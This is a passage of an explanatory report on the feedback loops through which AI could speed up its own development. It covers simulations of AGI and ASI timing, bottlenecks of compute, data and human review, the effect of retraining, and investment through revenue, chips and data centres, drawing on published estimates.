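Feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years in the smooth scenario, even though R never comes near 1. In the weak scenario, R peaks just above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, but AGI still arrives 11 years earlier than it would without feedback, and ASI 71 years earlier.

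In the fastest scenario, the step from AGI to ASI takes less time than the delay. The feedback that drives it comes entirely from systems that existed before AGI, because nothing learned from AGI has had time to speed up research. A half-year delay therefore slows amplification but doesn't guarantee half a year's warning between levels of capability.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev says that no direct measurements constrain the gain, the rise in χ or the growing difficulty, and that he chose the values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The positions of AGI and ASI on the scale are also illustrative. He set the path without feedback to reach AGI in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts, but those experts may already have assumed some help from AI. If so, the scenarios count part of the feedback twice.

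Burtsev also simulates groups of laboratories that learn from one another. In an open group, each laboratory's own R is below 1, but improvements spread so readily that the group amplifies them. AGI takes 9.75 years, and ASI follows 2.8 years later. In a group of closed laboratories, the leader starts with an R of exactly 1 but shares little, and ASI follows AGI by 6.1 years. The open group is faster even though he gave it less research effort and a longer delay, six months instead of about three and a half. Under these assumptions, which are equally illustrative, sharing makes up for slower cycles.

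### Software, chip designs and chip factories

Different parts of AI development have very different delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, compares a software loop with two hardware loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better tools for making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

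The table gives the estimates for each loop. The chance of acceleration is estimated for the loop running alone, after full automation, without obstacles such as regulation. Room for growth is how far the loop could raise effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software quality.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
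| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips: many months | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | about 80% | about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and his co-authors call these numbers very rough. If they are even approximately right, the software loop, which is the fastest, is the least likely to accelerate by itself. Software research has to keep finding new ideas, whereas robots that can build every part of a factory could double their number and then build twice as much. Chip production is therefore more likely to accelerate, but each cycle currently takes years.

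They expect AI to automate software research first, partly because it is entirely virtual and partly because AI companies can collect data on their own work. Rapid acceleration in software could then fade after roughly a thousandfold improvement, with chips driving a slower acceleration years later. Or software might never accelerate alone, and growth through all three loops might start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. In their fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and helps shorten the delays in the chip loops before software reaches its limits.

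The delays also vary within each loop. A factory can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but improving the machines that print chips takes longer because someone has to build and install the new ones. Forethought argues that the slowest steps need not limit the overall pace, because AI will speed up the fast parts first and the resulting progress will shorten the slow ones.

Estimates of how far physical delays could shrink are largely guesses. Forethought considers the theoretical possibility of effective compute doubling every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. For chip production, it cites the example of fruit flies, which each have a small brain and can double their numbers in days. It concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. The example makes very fast production of computing hardware seem physically possible, but it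 doesn't show how to build a chip factory in a week.

### Can laboratories shorten or skip training?

The time needed to train a new model is the obvious candidate for a minimum cycle length in software. Eth and Davidson discuss AI systems that make their successors quicker to train. Ord notes that if this could go on forever, training times might shrink fast enough for a singularity. Eth and Davidson don't claim that it could, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that stops the process.

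Davidson estimated the effect of training in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His central guess is that software has to double about five times before software research becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. A company can halve training time by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, rather than a better model with the same compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

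Training time matters more if acceleration would otherwise be extremely fast. If the pace of progress would have doubled after one doubling of software, doubling it takes two doublings of software once training time is included.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI has just taken over all AI research and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. One version includes retraining and splits computing power equally between research and continuous training. The other leaves out retraining, so new algorithms take effect at once and research gets all the computing power. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity.

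| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, first run takes 30 days | Retraining, first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with only 20% longer in the simpler calculation. The simpler calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten training as research speeds up, so runs are already short by the time AI does all the work. In the spreadsheet, full automation comes as a surprise while training still takes one to three months. Retraining therefore slows a sudden explosion more than a gradual one.

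The spreadsheet reaches infinity despite retraining because its training is continuous and becomes more efficient without limit, an assumption Ord rejects. If training had a minimum time, every entry in the two retraining columns would be infinite, although the model could still cover most of the same progress at high speed.

Companies seem to have plenty of room to shorten training. Going from 100 days to one day would use up a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a tiny part of the trillionfold gain that Forethought considers possible. But this works only if companies can divide the training among enough chips. Davidson acknowledges that if they can't, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

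Laboratories can also improve an existing model without retraining it, through fine-tuning, better prompts, better tools or more efficient ways to run it. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements of this kind help as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. Some take only a day to implement and test. But on Davidson's central guess, a 30-fold gain, or about five doublings, would double the pace of research only once. Combining several such improvements could achieve more. Forethought expects their returns to diminish eventually, after which the time needed to train new models would again limit acceleration. Skipping training therefore seems more likely to speed up research at first than to sustain acceleration.

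Training was also only part of the cycle when Davidson wrote his note in March 2025. A training run took about three months, while one to two years passed between frontier models, the most capable models of their time. If the steps had not overlapped, eliminating training would have shortened the cycle by only an eighth to a quarter. The actual reduction may have been smaller, because researchers can keep improving algorithms while a model trains.

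Release dates are a poor guide to how long a cycle currently takes. A company may release several models based on one training run, or use a new model in its own research long before customers can. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the initial training on large amounts of data and the later training on tasks with checkable answers.

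## Bottlenecks that weaken the loop

A feedback loop can weaken even if nobody interferes with it. Research needs data, chips for experiments, and people who decide what to do with the results. If these don't grow as fast as the AI workforce, each further 1% increase in AI capability raises research output by a smaller percentage than the last. This decline in the elasticity of research output to AI capability weakens the loop.

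In a METR note, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say an acceleration could fade because of shortages of data, training compute, experiments, or inference compute (the computing power for running AI models). They don't consider the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are complements if having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A courier firm with ten vans and ten drivers would deliver few extra parcels if it hired ten more drivers. Petrol and electric vans, by contrast, are substitutes, because either kind can deliver the same parcels.

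Most pairs of inputs are somewhere in between. Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's formula). A common formula for research effort F is

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is experimental compute and L is research labour, human and AI together. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. In the table, K and L both start at 1, and only labour grows.

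| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. If σ is 0.5 and compute has a weight of one half, 1% more labour at first adds 0.5% to research effort. Once labour has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only 0.09%, and after a hundredfold increase, 0.01%. The ceiling can still be high if σ is only slightly below 1 or if compute has a smaller weight.

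In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this means for an AI workforce on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates, as before, when λ is larger than β (the rising difficulty of ideas). If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and equal weights, the loop strength then drops from 1.1 to 0.8, so progress fades instead of accelerating.

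If σ is below 1, acceleration eventually stops unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion too.

### Estimating σ from company spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. σ is above 1 if compute per employee rises by more than 1% for each 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices.

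One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, used raw computing power and came out at 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. A second estimate counted compute in experiments close to the size of the leading models and came out at −0.10. The underlying model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

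The two results differ because the leading models grew so quickly. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Raw computing power was getting cheaper, so this suggests they were substituting it for labour. But each near-frontier experiment needed more and more computing power, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share on something getting more expensive suggests the companies couldn't do without it.

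Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates for different periods, for DeepMind alone, and with compute prices calculated another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar. But with those prices, σ for raw computing power was 0.89, and in their model the conclusion changes at 1. The margin of error includes 1, so this estimate supports neither conclusion.

The data are also weak. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Most importantly, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By contrast, the 10% estimate for OpenAI's final training runs that year implies nine times as much compute for research as for those runs. An error of a constant factor in the ratio would not affect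 σ, but a ratio that changed over the years could. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could then be badly wrong, because they effectively assumed the number of frontier experiments never changed.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still called the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute, but admit that this would be expensive. Using AI instead of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is for laboratories to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

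### Growth spurts

A loop can also weaken because AI improves only part of a process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary steps whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both steps start at an efficiency of 1 and AI improves only the second step's efficiency, A₂. Overall efficiency starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 when A₂ doubles, 0.91 when it grows tenfold, and 0.99 when it grows a hundredfold. Another hundredfold gain in A₂ would raise overall efficiency by only about 1%, because the first step already uses almost all the resources.

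A growth spurt is a temporary acceleration that ends when a part of the process that did not speed up becomes the limit. Another spurt can follow if AI learns to improve that part. A spurt can also end because a step has little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making a finished model cheaper to run than with designing new architectures. Testing a new architecture costs much more because researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether it works.

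### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple. Both slow down as fewer apples remain within their reach.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples. A robot can reach 60 of them, and for the same money it finds those 60 five times as fast as a person would. The table shows how many apples are left if the robot or the person picks alone.

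| Units of money spent | Apples left by the robot | Apples left by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 82 |
| 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 5 | 40 | 37 |
| 10 | 40 | 14 |

The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on the robot and the rest on people. After those 1.8 units, 10 low apples and 40 high ones are left, and a little more money buys as many apples from a person as from the robot.

In most models of the research loop, better AI raises the pace of progress for as long as it is in use. In the apple-picking model, a new AI system causes a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human pace until a more capable system arrives. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. By Cunningham and Shetty's loose estimates, agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied optimisation problem as much as a professional could in a week to a month.

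One example is a public contest to train a model to a fixed, GPT-2-like standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a training method that came from human research, cut the training time by 21% in one step, while two improvements from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because Muon came early in the contest, when much larger reductions were still possible.

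The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, all of which Karpathy had missed. Together they made training about 11% faster, but they were mostly minor adjustments, such as changes to numerical settings, and he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

The model allows for self-sustaining acceleration. When the apples are improvements to AI itself, picking them makes the robot taller. If there are enough apples just above its current reach, each generation grows by more than the one before. Cunningham and Shetty say growth becomes explosive if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them more than double the next generation's. Nobody knows how many improvements are just out of reach. The model leaves out AI's help to human researchers, which could speed up picking the high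 apples.

### Work that waits for people

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction at almost every stage. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but thinks more agents and compute will bring more repetition and waste. He argues that agents are good at improving a single score, while a leading model has to do many things well at once. He says over 90% of the difficulty in refining a trained model is in the last 1–3% of performance.

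Supervision is another limit. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents based on similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. And even if agents worked without supervision, company leaders would still decide who gets the computing power.

Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential. This prediction is hard to test because he doesn't name a measure of progress. He bases it on professional experience rather than measurements.

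Part of his argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the job takes 28% of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to 5. If AI instead did 95% of the job, still ten times as fast, the speed-up would be about 6.9. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise identifies the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks as the key factors.

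As AI improves, the share of tasks that require people can shrink. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% rise in the level of technology reduces this share by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 0.5%, a fourfold rise in technology cuts the share from 20% to 10%, which under Amdahl's law doubles the maximum speed-up from fivefold to tenfold. People would still limit the speed-up, but the limit would keep rising as technology improved.

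Companies can also reorganise work to avoid a bottleneck, but this takes time. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug makers, who in the 1990s got around Western research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. This reshaped the industry only after years of trial and error and dealing with regulators.

### From code to finished products

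Software companies offer the best field evidence of gains shrinking along the way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Part of this rise may have had causes other than AI. The study's main estimate is that AI use made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure.

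Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, so their number rose only about 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers.

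Careful human review was therefore scarce, but the company got around the shortage with AI reviewers and lighter checks. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, and neither did quick follow-up fixes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures of quality miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. They also expect most companies to gain less, because this one had many new projects and no limit on AI spending. In the company's older code, AI use raised output by a statistically insignificant 12%, compared with 44% in newer code.

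AI code sometimes gets as much human attention as human code, or more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI involvement, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with it. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific AI users account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds was the same, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

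Even accepted code may not lead to a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the coding activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by their commits, or saved changes. Autocomplete tools raised activity by 40%, interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total usage did not rise.

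Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which makes them strong complements. With equal weights, as in the earlier table, unlimited AI effort could then raise output by only 26%. But some of the shrinkage may have other causes. People have limited time to use apps, no matter how many are published, and some recent projects may not have been released yet.

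The results also don't transfer directly to AI laboratories, which can use an internal tool as soon as it works, without publishing or selling it. Neither study measured how much is lost between writing code and finding a better training method, which is the relevant loss for the research loop.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Running smaller experiments, the usual answer to a shortage of experimental compute, gives a one-time increase in how many a laboratory can run. If a trial at a thousandth of the size of a frontier model were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-time increase like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI kept learning to draw the same conclusions from ever smaller trials. Small trials can also mislead, because some algorithms help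 only at large scale.

Better AI could also choose experiments more carefully. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that the value of this depends on how predictable good ideas are. Suppose one of 1,000 possible changes to a training method works. If the results are random, even a brilliant researcher needs about 500 trials on average to find it. If patterns let the researcher rule out 990 changes in advance, the average falls to five or six. AI research is presumably somewhere in between, so intelligence can replace some experiments but not all.

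### Training data that AI can produce

An early sceptical essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, argued that human-written training data were unlikely to take AI beyond human ability. It acknowledged that training models on synthetic data, meaning data produced by other models, might overcome this limit.

In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models, Lambert says that synthetic data made experiments on refining models after their initial training much cheaper and faster, but only once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. Earlier models such as Llama 2 were not reliable enough. Better models had eased a limit on further AI progress, so a bottleneck that researchers measure with one generation of models may be much weaker for the next.

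Technologik notes that synthetic data work best where feedback is plentiful and clear. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of existing data probably gives only a one-time boost. They see more room for growth in the data used after initial training, since AI could help design the tasks that later models are trained on.

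## How revenue, chips and power feed back into AI progress

A company that is short of experimental compute can also buy more with the money its models bring in. This investment loop would work even if AI did no research. But it runs through customers, investors, chip factories and power stations, so each cycle takes much longer than a cycle of the research loop.

### From better models to money

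The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October and November 2026 ahead of a planned stock market listing. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth has slowed, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Based on the figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, revenue in the second quarter was about two and a half times that of the first, then rose by almost 50% in the third. If this slower rate lasted a year, revenue would still more than quadruple.

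OpenAI has published less. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Run rates are unaudited, and results for part of a year, like Anthropic's for 2026, normally are too.

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their spending largely with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect future models to earn. This investment can therefore arrive years before the revenue. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $965 billion in less than a year, ending with its May 2026 funding round, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Expectations can also fall quickly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some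 investors cut their estimate of the company's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week that autumn.

### From money to orders

Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and about $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that such spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

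A company that orders computing capacity late pays more or turns customers away, while one that orders early may be left with capacity it can't use, which is how overbuilding starts. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, Anthropic's loss was largely due to $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. The company has also committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing power through 2045, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

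Much of the capacity belongs to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their capital spending as $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, though the 2026 figure must include an estimate for the end of the year. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) points out that some of this money pays for data centre leases and power contracts that will provide capacity only later.

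### From orders to working chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 the total passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

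The stock of installed chips can grow faster than annual purchases for a while, but not indefinitely. Suppose purchases of 70 chips raised the stock from 30 to 100 last year. If purchases rise 2.5-fold to 175 this year, the stock grows 2.75-fold to 275. If they rise 2.5-fold again next year, to about 438, the stock grows 2.6-fold to about 713. Unless sales growth speeds up again, growth in installed computing power should therefore fall from 3.3-fold towards 2.5-fold a year.

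The delay between placing an order and having working capacity depends on the size of the order. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated what an AI company needs at each level of investment and how long it has to wait to get it.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
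| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Build times vary widely between projects. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will take four to five years. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. The manufacturing machines for a chip factory upgrade take 12 to 18 months just to arrive.

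The table leaves out grid connections and memory factories, either of which could add to the wait. Memory accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the waiting time. The longer wait also slows growth, because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They prefer to pay for a smaller one and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Computing power grows 3.2-fold a year if each tenfold step takes two years, but only 2.2-fold if it takes three. Epoch AI estimates that longer waits would postpone a trillion-dollar collection of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

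Epoch AI concedes that the delay per step could be much smaller than that. Investors might learn to predict returns before a product is finished, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. So far the slowdown is hard to see. The 2.5-fold growth in chip sales may have weakened further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant.

### From chips to larger training runs

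The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, faster than the total stock of chips has grown. AI companies can keep this up by using a larger share of their chips for training or buying a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

But this cannot continue for long. Suppose the three companies start with 25% of the industry's computing power and increase theirs fourfold a year, while the industry's total grows 2.5-fold. Their share would rise to 40% after one year and 64% after two, and would reach 100% during the third. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

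Training also competes with serving customers for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites estimates that the number of tokens (pieces of text) the world's chips can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. When a company uses more chips to train a model that will earn revenue later, it has fewer to serve the customers who provide revenue now. If it neglects those customers, they may leave, and the fall in demand may then convince managers that the company never needed more chips.

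### When the investment loop accelerates progress

Cunningham and colleagues work out when research and investment together would produce self-sustaining acceleration. They add up three effects of more capable AI:

- AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.
- Money from AI pays for training compute and data, which raise capability even with the same algorithms.
- Money from AI pays for experiments and for running more AI researchers, which also speeds up the search for algorithms.

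Each effect has a strength, and progress accelerates if the three add up to more than 1. In simplified notation, the condition is

gq/β + m(t + d) + mg(e + k)/β > 1

The letters stand for elasticities, apart from β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation:

- g is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.
- q is how much algorithmic discovery speeds up with AI capability.
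- m is how much revenue rises with capability.
- t and d are how much capability rises with training compute and with data.
- e and k are how much discovery speeds up with experimental compute and with inference compute.

Suppose β, g and t are 0.5, q and e are 0.4, k is 0.2, d is 0.1 and m is 0.6. The research loop then contributes 0.4 and the two investment terms contribute 0.36 each. No single contribution is enough to make progress accelerate, but their total of 1.12 is. If m were 0.3, the total would be 0.76 and progress would fade.

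The condition assumes that 1% more revenue lets a company add chips and data 1% faster. It leaves out changes in chip prices and in investors' mood. Nobody knows whether the condition holds, because it depends on five quantities (m, t, d, e and k) that the research loop alone does not require. Cunningham and colleagues leave the estimate for future work.

For a single company, m could be large, since it can win customers from its rivals. For a whole economy, m measures how much output rises with capability, and it looks small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by only 0.8% over the next three years.

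The condition also contains no delays, so it doesn't show how quickly any acceleration would happen. Training a new model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate, while new data centres and chip factories take one to five years. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues leave the investment loop out of their own estimate of whether progress is accelerating.

### How much a compute slowdown would postpone

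*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach particular time horizons if computing power grew more slowly.

They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows Jones's equation, but with experimental compute in place of researchers, so in the long run it grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the result is

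growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Doubling all compute would then lengthen the time horizon by about 37% directly, and by about 85% once the extra experiments had improved the algorithms.

Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which in this model means that γ stayed constant. If γ remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

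To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so differences between them come mainly from compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose almost linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive evidence.

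The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. It assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that computing power per dollar keeps improving as fast as before. On this path, growth slows from about 2028, and AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches a one-month horizon seven years later than on the trend.

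A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress they require happens after it starts. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months once it starts. A milestone 4 doublings away at that point comes 28 months late, and one 12 doublings away comes 7 years late.

Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If the levelling-off at the top is real, the delays get much longer. A one-week horizon would come seven years late, compared with two years late in the main forecast.

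The most important assumption is that a shortage of computing power, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a software-only explosion from the start. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is less pessimistic. It expects compute limits to slow growth somewhat, but also expects companies to partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It suggests that AI will probably do a substantial part of the research once time horizons reach tens of hours.

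The 2033 date already looks too late. METR's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, though imprecise, is at least 16 hours, which leaves only about 3.4 doublings to a month of working time (about 167 hours). At seven months each, these would take two years and finish around when the projected slowdown begins. Planned growth in computing capacity also remains steep for the next few years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. The forecast is more useful for what it implies about high reliability and later milestones, such as a one-year horizon.

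### Spending cannot outgrow the economy

Spending on AI has been growing much faster than the income that pays for it. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis which found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing about 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would have to use their reserves, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

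Borrowing only postpones the limit. If hyperscalers' spending kept growing 70% a year from $777 billion, it would exceed $150 trillion in ten years, more than the world now produces in a year. Long before then, AI revenue would have to cover the spending, or spending would have to grow no faster than the economy. Cunningham and colleagues mention the worry that AI research could "run out of GDP". The limit would rise if AI made the economy grow much faster, which is the economy-wide version of the investment loop.

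If spending stopped growing, computing power would still increase as chips improved. If chips offered 40% more computing power per dollar each year, for example, computing power would eventually grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a time horizon that used to double every 7 months would then double about every 25 months.

In forecasts that Vanguard collected, financial analysts expect hyperscalers' spending to rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then level off, staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Their average forecast of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

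### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

Because data centres take years to build, companies and investors have to decide on them using forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A widely believed forecast of rapid progress helps companies raise more money and buy more chips, which makes rapid progress more likely. A forecast of stagnation can have the opposite effect. Even the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues model comes from OpenAI's spending forecast, which depended on how much the company expected to earn.

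Predictions have long influenced progress in the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chipmakers came to treat this prediction, known as Moore's law, as a target. From the 1990s they published joint roadmaps of what each part of the industry had to achieve by when. A supplier of manufacturing machines could then develop the next generation years ahead, expecting chip designers and rival suppliers to be ready at the same time. The prediction held partly because so many companies planned around it, but technical obstacles still slowed progress in the 2010s.

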